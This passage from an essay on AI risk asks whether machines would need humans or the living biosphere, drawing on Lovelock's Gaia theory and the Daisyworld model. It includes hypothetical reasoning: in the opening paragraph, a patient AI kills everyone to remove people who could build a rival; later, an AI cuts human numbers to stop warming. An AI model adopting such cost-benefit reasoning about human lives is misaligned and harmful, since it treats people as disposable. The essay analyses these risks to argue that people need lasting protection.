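People's usefulness would protect them less than these stages suggest. Suppose that machines have just reached adequacy and that killing everyone would cut their output by 90 percent. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 3.3 years. A patient AI would lose less than a billionth of its potential resources to this delay, and might accept that to be rid of people who could build a rival. An AI in a race with other AIs could not accept the drop in output. If an AI had no rivals, people's usefulness would mostly stop protecting them once machines reached adequacy, even though people would still be doing a lot of valuable work.

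### Gaia theory and Daisyworld

Lovelock argues that machines could still need the biosphere after they stop needing human labour. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed Gaia theory, which treats the Earth's rocks, air, oceans and living things as one system that keeps the surface fit for life. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* cites figures from his book showing that the Sun now gives off about 20 percent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago. Lovelock thinks life has kept the planet cool despite this, mainly because plants and algae remove carbon dioxide from the air.

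Critics objected that organisms can't plan a climate. Lovelock's answer was Daisyworld, an imaginary planet that regulates its temperature without any planning. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, set out the equations. The planet has grey soil and two kinds of daisy, and the model works as follows:

1. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing below 5 °C or above 40 °C. At a local temperature T, their growth rate is 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)².
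2. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare soil, so they are warmer than their surroundings and they warm the planet. White daisies reflect more light, so they are cooler and they cool the planet.
3. The area of each kind changes at the rate: area × (share of ground still bare × growth rate − death rate).
4. Under a faint sun, the black daisies' warmth helps them spread, and the planet warms. As the sun brightens they become too hot, white daisies replace them, and the planet cools.

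When the areas stop changing, the bracket in step 3 must be zero for both kinds. Both have the same bare ground and death rate, so their growth rates must be equal. One kind is warmer, and the growth curve is symmetrical, so their temperatures must be equally far above and below 22.5 °C. With Watson and Lovelock's numbers, black daisies settle at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C. Both then grow at a rate of 0.918. The death rate is 0.3, so 0.3 ÷ 0.918, or about 33 percent, of the ground stays bare. None of these values depends on the sun's brightness, which changes only the proportions of black and white daisies.

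Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report that in *Daisyworld*, black and white daisies both survive while the sun's brightness is between 75 and 138 percent of its standard value. As the sun brightens over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 6 to 52 °C, while Daisyworld cools slightly, from about 26 to 20 °C. If the sun grows much brighter, the white daisies die out abruptly, and they can't return until it has dimmed to well below the brightness that killed them.

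Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not modelling the Earth. Wood and colleagues call the model a special case because whatever helps a daisy locally also changes the planet's temperature in the same direction, which is uncommon in nature. Other researchers have built versions in which life destroys the regulation. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) list an objection about "cheats", daisies that grow faster because they put nothing into changing their colour.

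Watson later moved away from the idea that any living planet regulates its climate, according to the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*. He suggested that complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable, so observers would find themselves on such a planet even if stability were rare. Daisyworld shows that regulation without planning is possible, but not that the Earth works this way or that living things would keep cooling it for the machines.

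### Whether machines need life to keep cool

Lovelock applied Gaia theory to AI in his book *Novacene* (2019). In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from the book, he predicts that electronic beings will soon think far better than people. He argues that they will not go to war with humans because "initially at least" they will need the whole living world to regulate the climate, and so "Gaia will keep the peace". The journalist Bryan Appleyard, who edited the book, explains in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that the argument assumes these beings would be about as vulnerable to heat as people are.

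The danger he has in mind is remote. The Sun brightens by about 1 percent every 100 million years. By the arithmetic used earlier for waste heat, 1 percent more absorbed sunlight would eventually warm the Earth by about 2 °C. To cancel that warming, plants would have to remove about as much carbon dioxide as people have added to the air since the Industrial Revolution. If the world's energy use doubled every year, its waste heat would cause the same warming in six years.

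Machines would suffer some extra warming if they let the biosphere die. The air holds about 900 billion tonnes of carbon and living things about 550 billion. If all of that carbon ended up in the air, the warming would be roughly

3 °C × log₂(1,450 ÷ 900) ≈ 2 °C

Carbon from dead soils could add several degrees more. Over hundreds of thousands of years, the loss of plants would also slow the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Billions of people could die in such a climate, but most electronics would need only somewhat more cooling. Machines would have good reason to prevent a runaway greenhouse effect that left the Earth as hot as Venus, but they wouldn't need forests to do it.

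Mirrors in space could cool the Earth instead. The Earth presents a disc of about 128 million square kilometres to the Sun, so blocking 1 percent of the light would take at least 1.3 million square kilometres of mirrors, roughly the area of Peru. Machines would have 100 million years to put them up. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, Lovelock told an interviewer that such projects would be "well within their capability". The Economist's review, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, also says the machines would probably cool the planet by other means as well as by preserving life.

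Even if machines did need life to cool the Earth, they would need plants, algae and microbes, which were at work for billions of years before people existed. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism. But he expected the new beings to think about 10,000 times faster than humans, so they would have little need for human intelligence.

People are also warming the planet. An AI that relied on Gaia for cooling would have a reason to stop them from burning coal and clearing forests, and it could do that by reducing their numbers. As with vultures and bees, it would have a selfish reason to protect the useful function, but not every species. When Watson and Lovelock changed their model so that clouds formed over the black daisies, the white daisies died out and the temperature remained stable.

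Lovelock imagined machines keeping some humans to look at, as people visit Kew Gardens in London to look at plants. That would depend on the machines' curiosity, which an indifferent AI might satisfy with a few specimens or good records.

### Lovelock's own doubts

Lovelock did not expect the peace to last. Euronews (2019) quotes his book: "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die". He thought the new beings might remake the planet to suit themselves and replace green plants with electronic ones that generate power. In *Novacene* he writes that the planet's self-regulation might then no longer serve only today's kind of biosphere. Euronews adds that oxygen levels would fall sharply without plants, though that would take millions of years.

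Lovelock also undercut his main reason for expecting machines to cooperate. Powell (2019) asked him in an interview, *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, whether the new beings could survive the warming Sun. Lovelock answered that they might not worry about it, because it would seem unbelievably far off to such fast thinkers. At 10,000 times human speed, 100 million years would feel like a trillion. Appleyard reports that Lovelock expected the age of cooperation to last only about a century. A danger so remote could hardly explain why machines would cooperate for even that long.

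### Which needs would last

The table compares these two needs with a third, a place to get rid of heat.

| What machines need | How long they would need it | Whom the need protects |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Perhaps 10 to 50 years, possibly longer | Skilled workers, the people who support them, and enough farmland for both |
| Living things that cool the Earth | Until mirrors or other machinery can do it more easily | Plants, algae and microbes, and people only where they share the same climate |
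| Surroundings cool enough to absorb heat | As long as machines stay on the Earth | People only if machines keep the surface far cooler than most electronics require |

The need for human labour is the only one of the three that protects people directly. It is strong now, but companies are spending heavily to end it. It could end in the 2030s if Cotra is right, or in the 2070s on Lee's median estimate. The Sun's brightening would not become a problem for machines until tens of millions of years after that, if ever. People would therefore have to secure any lasting protection while machines still could not run without them.
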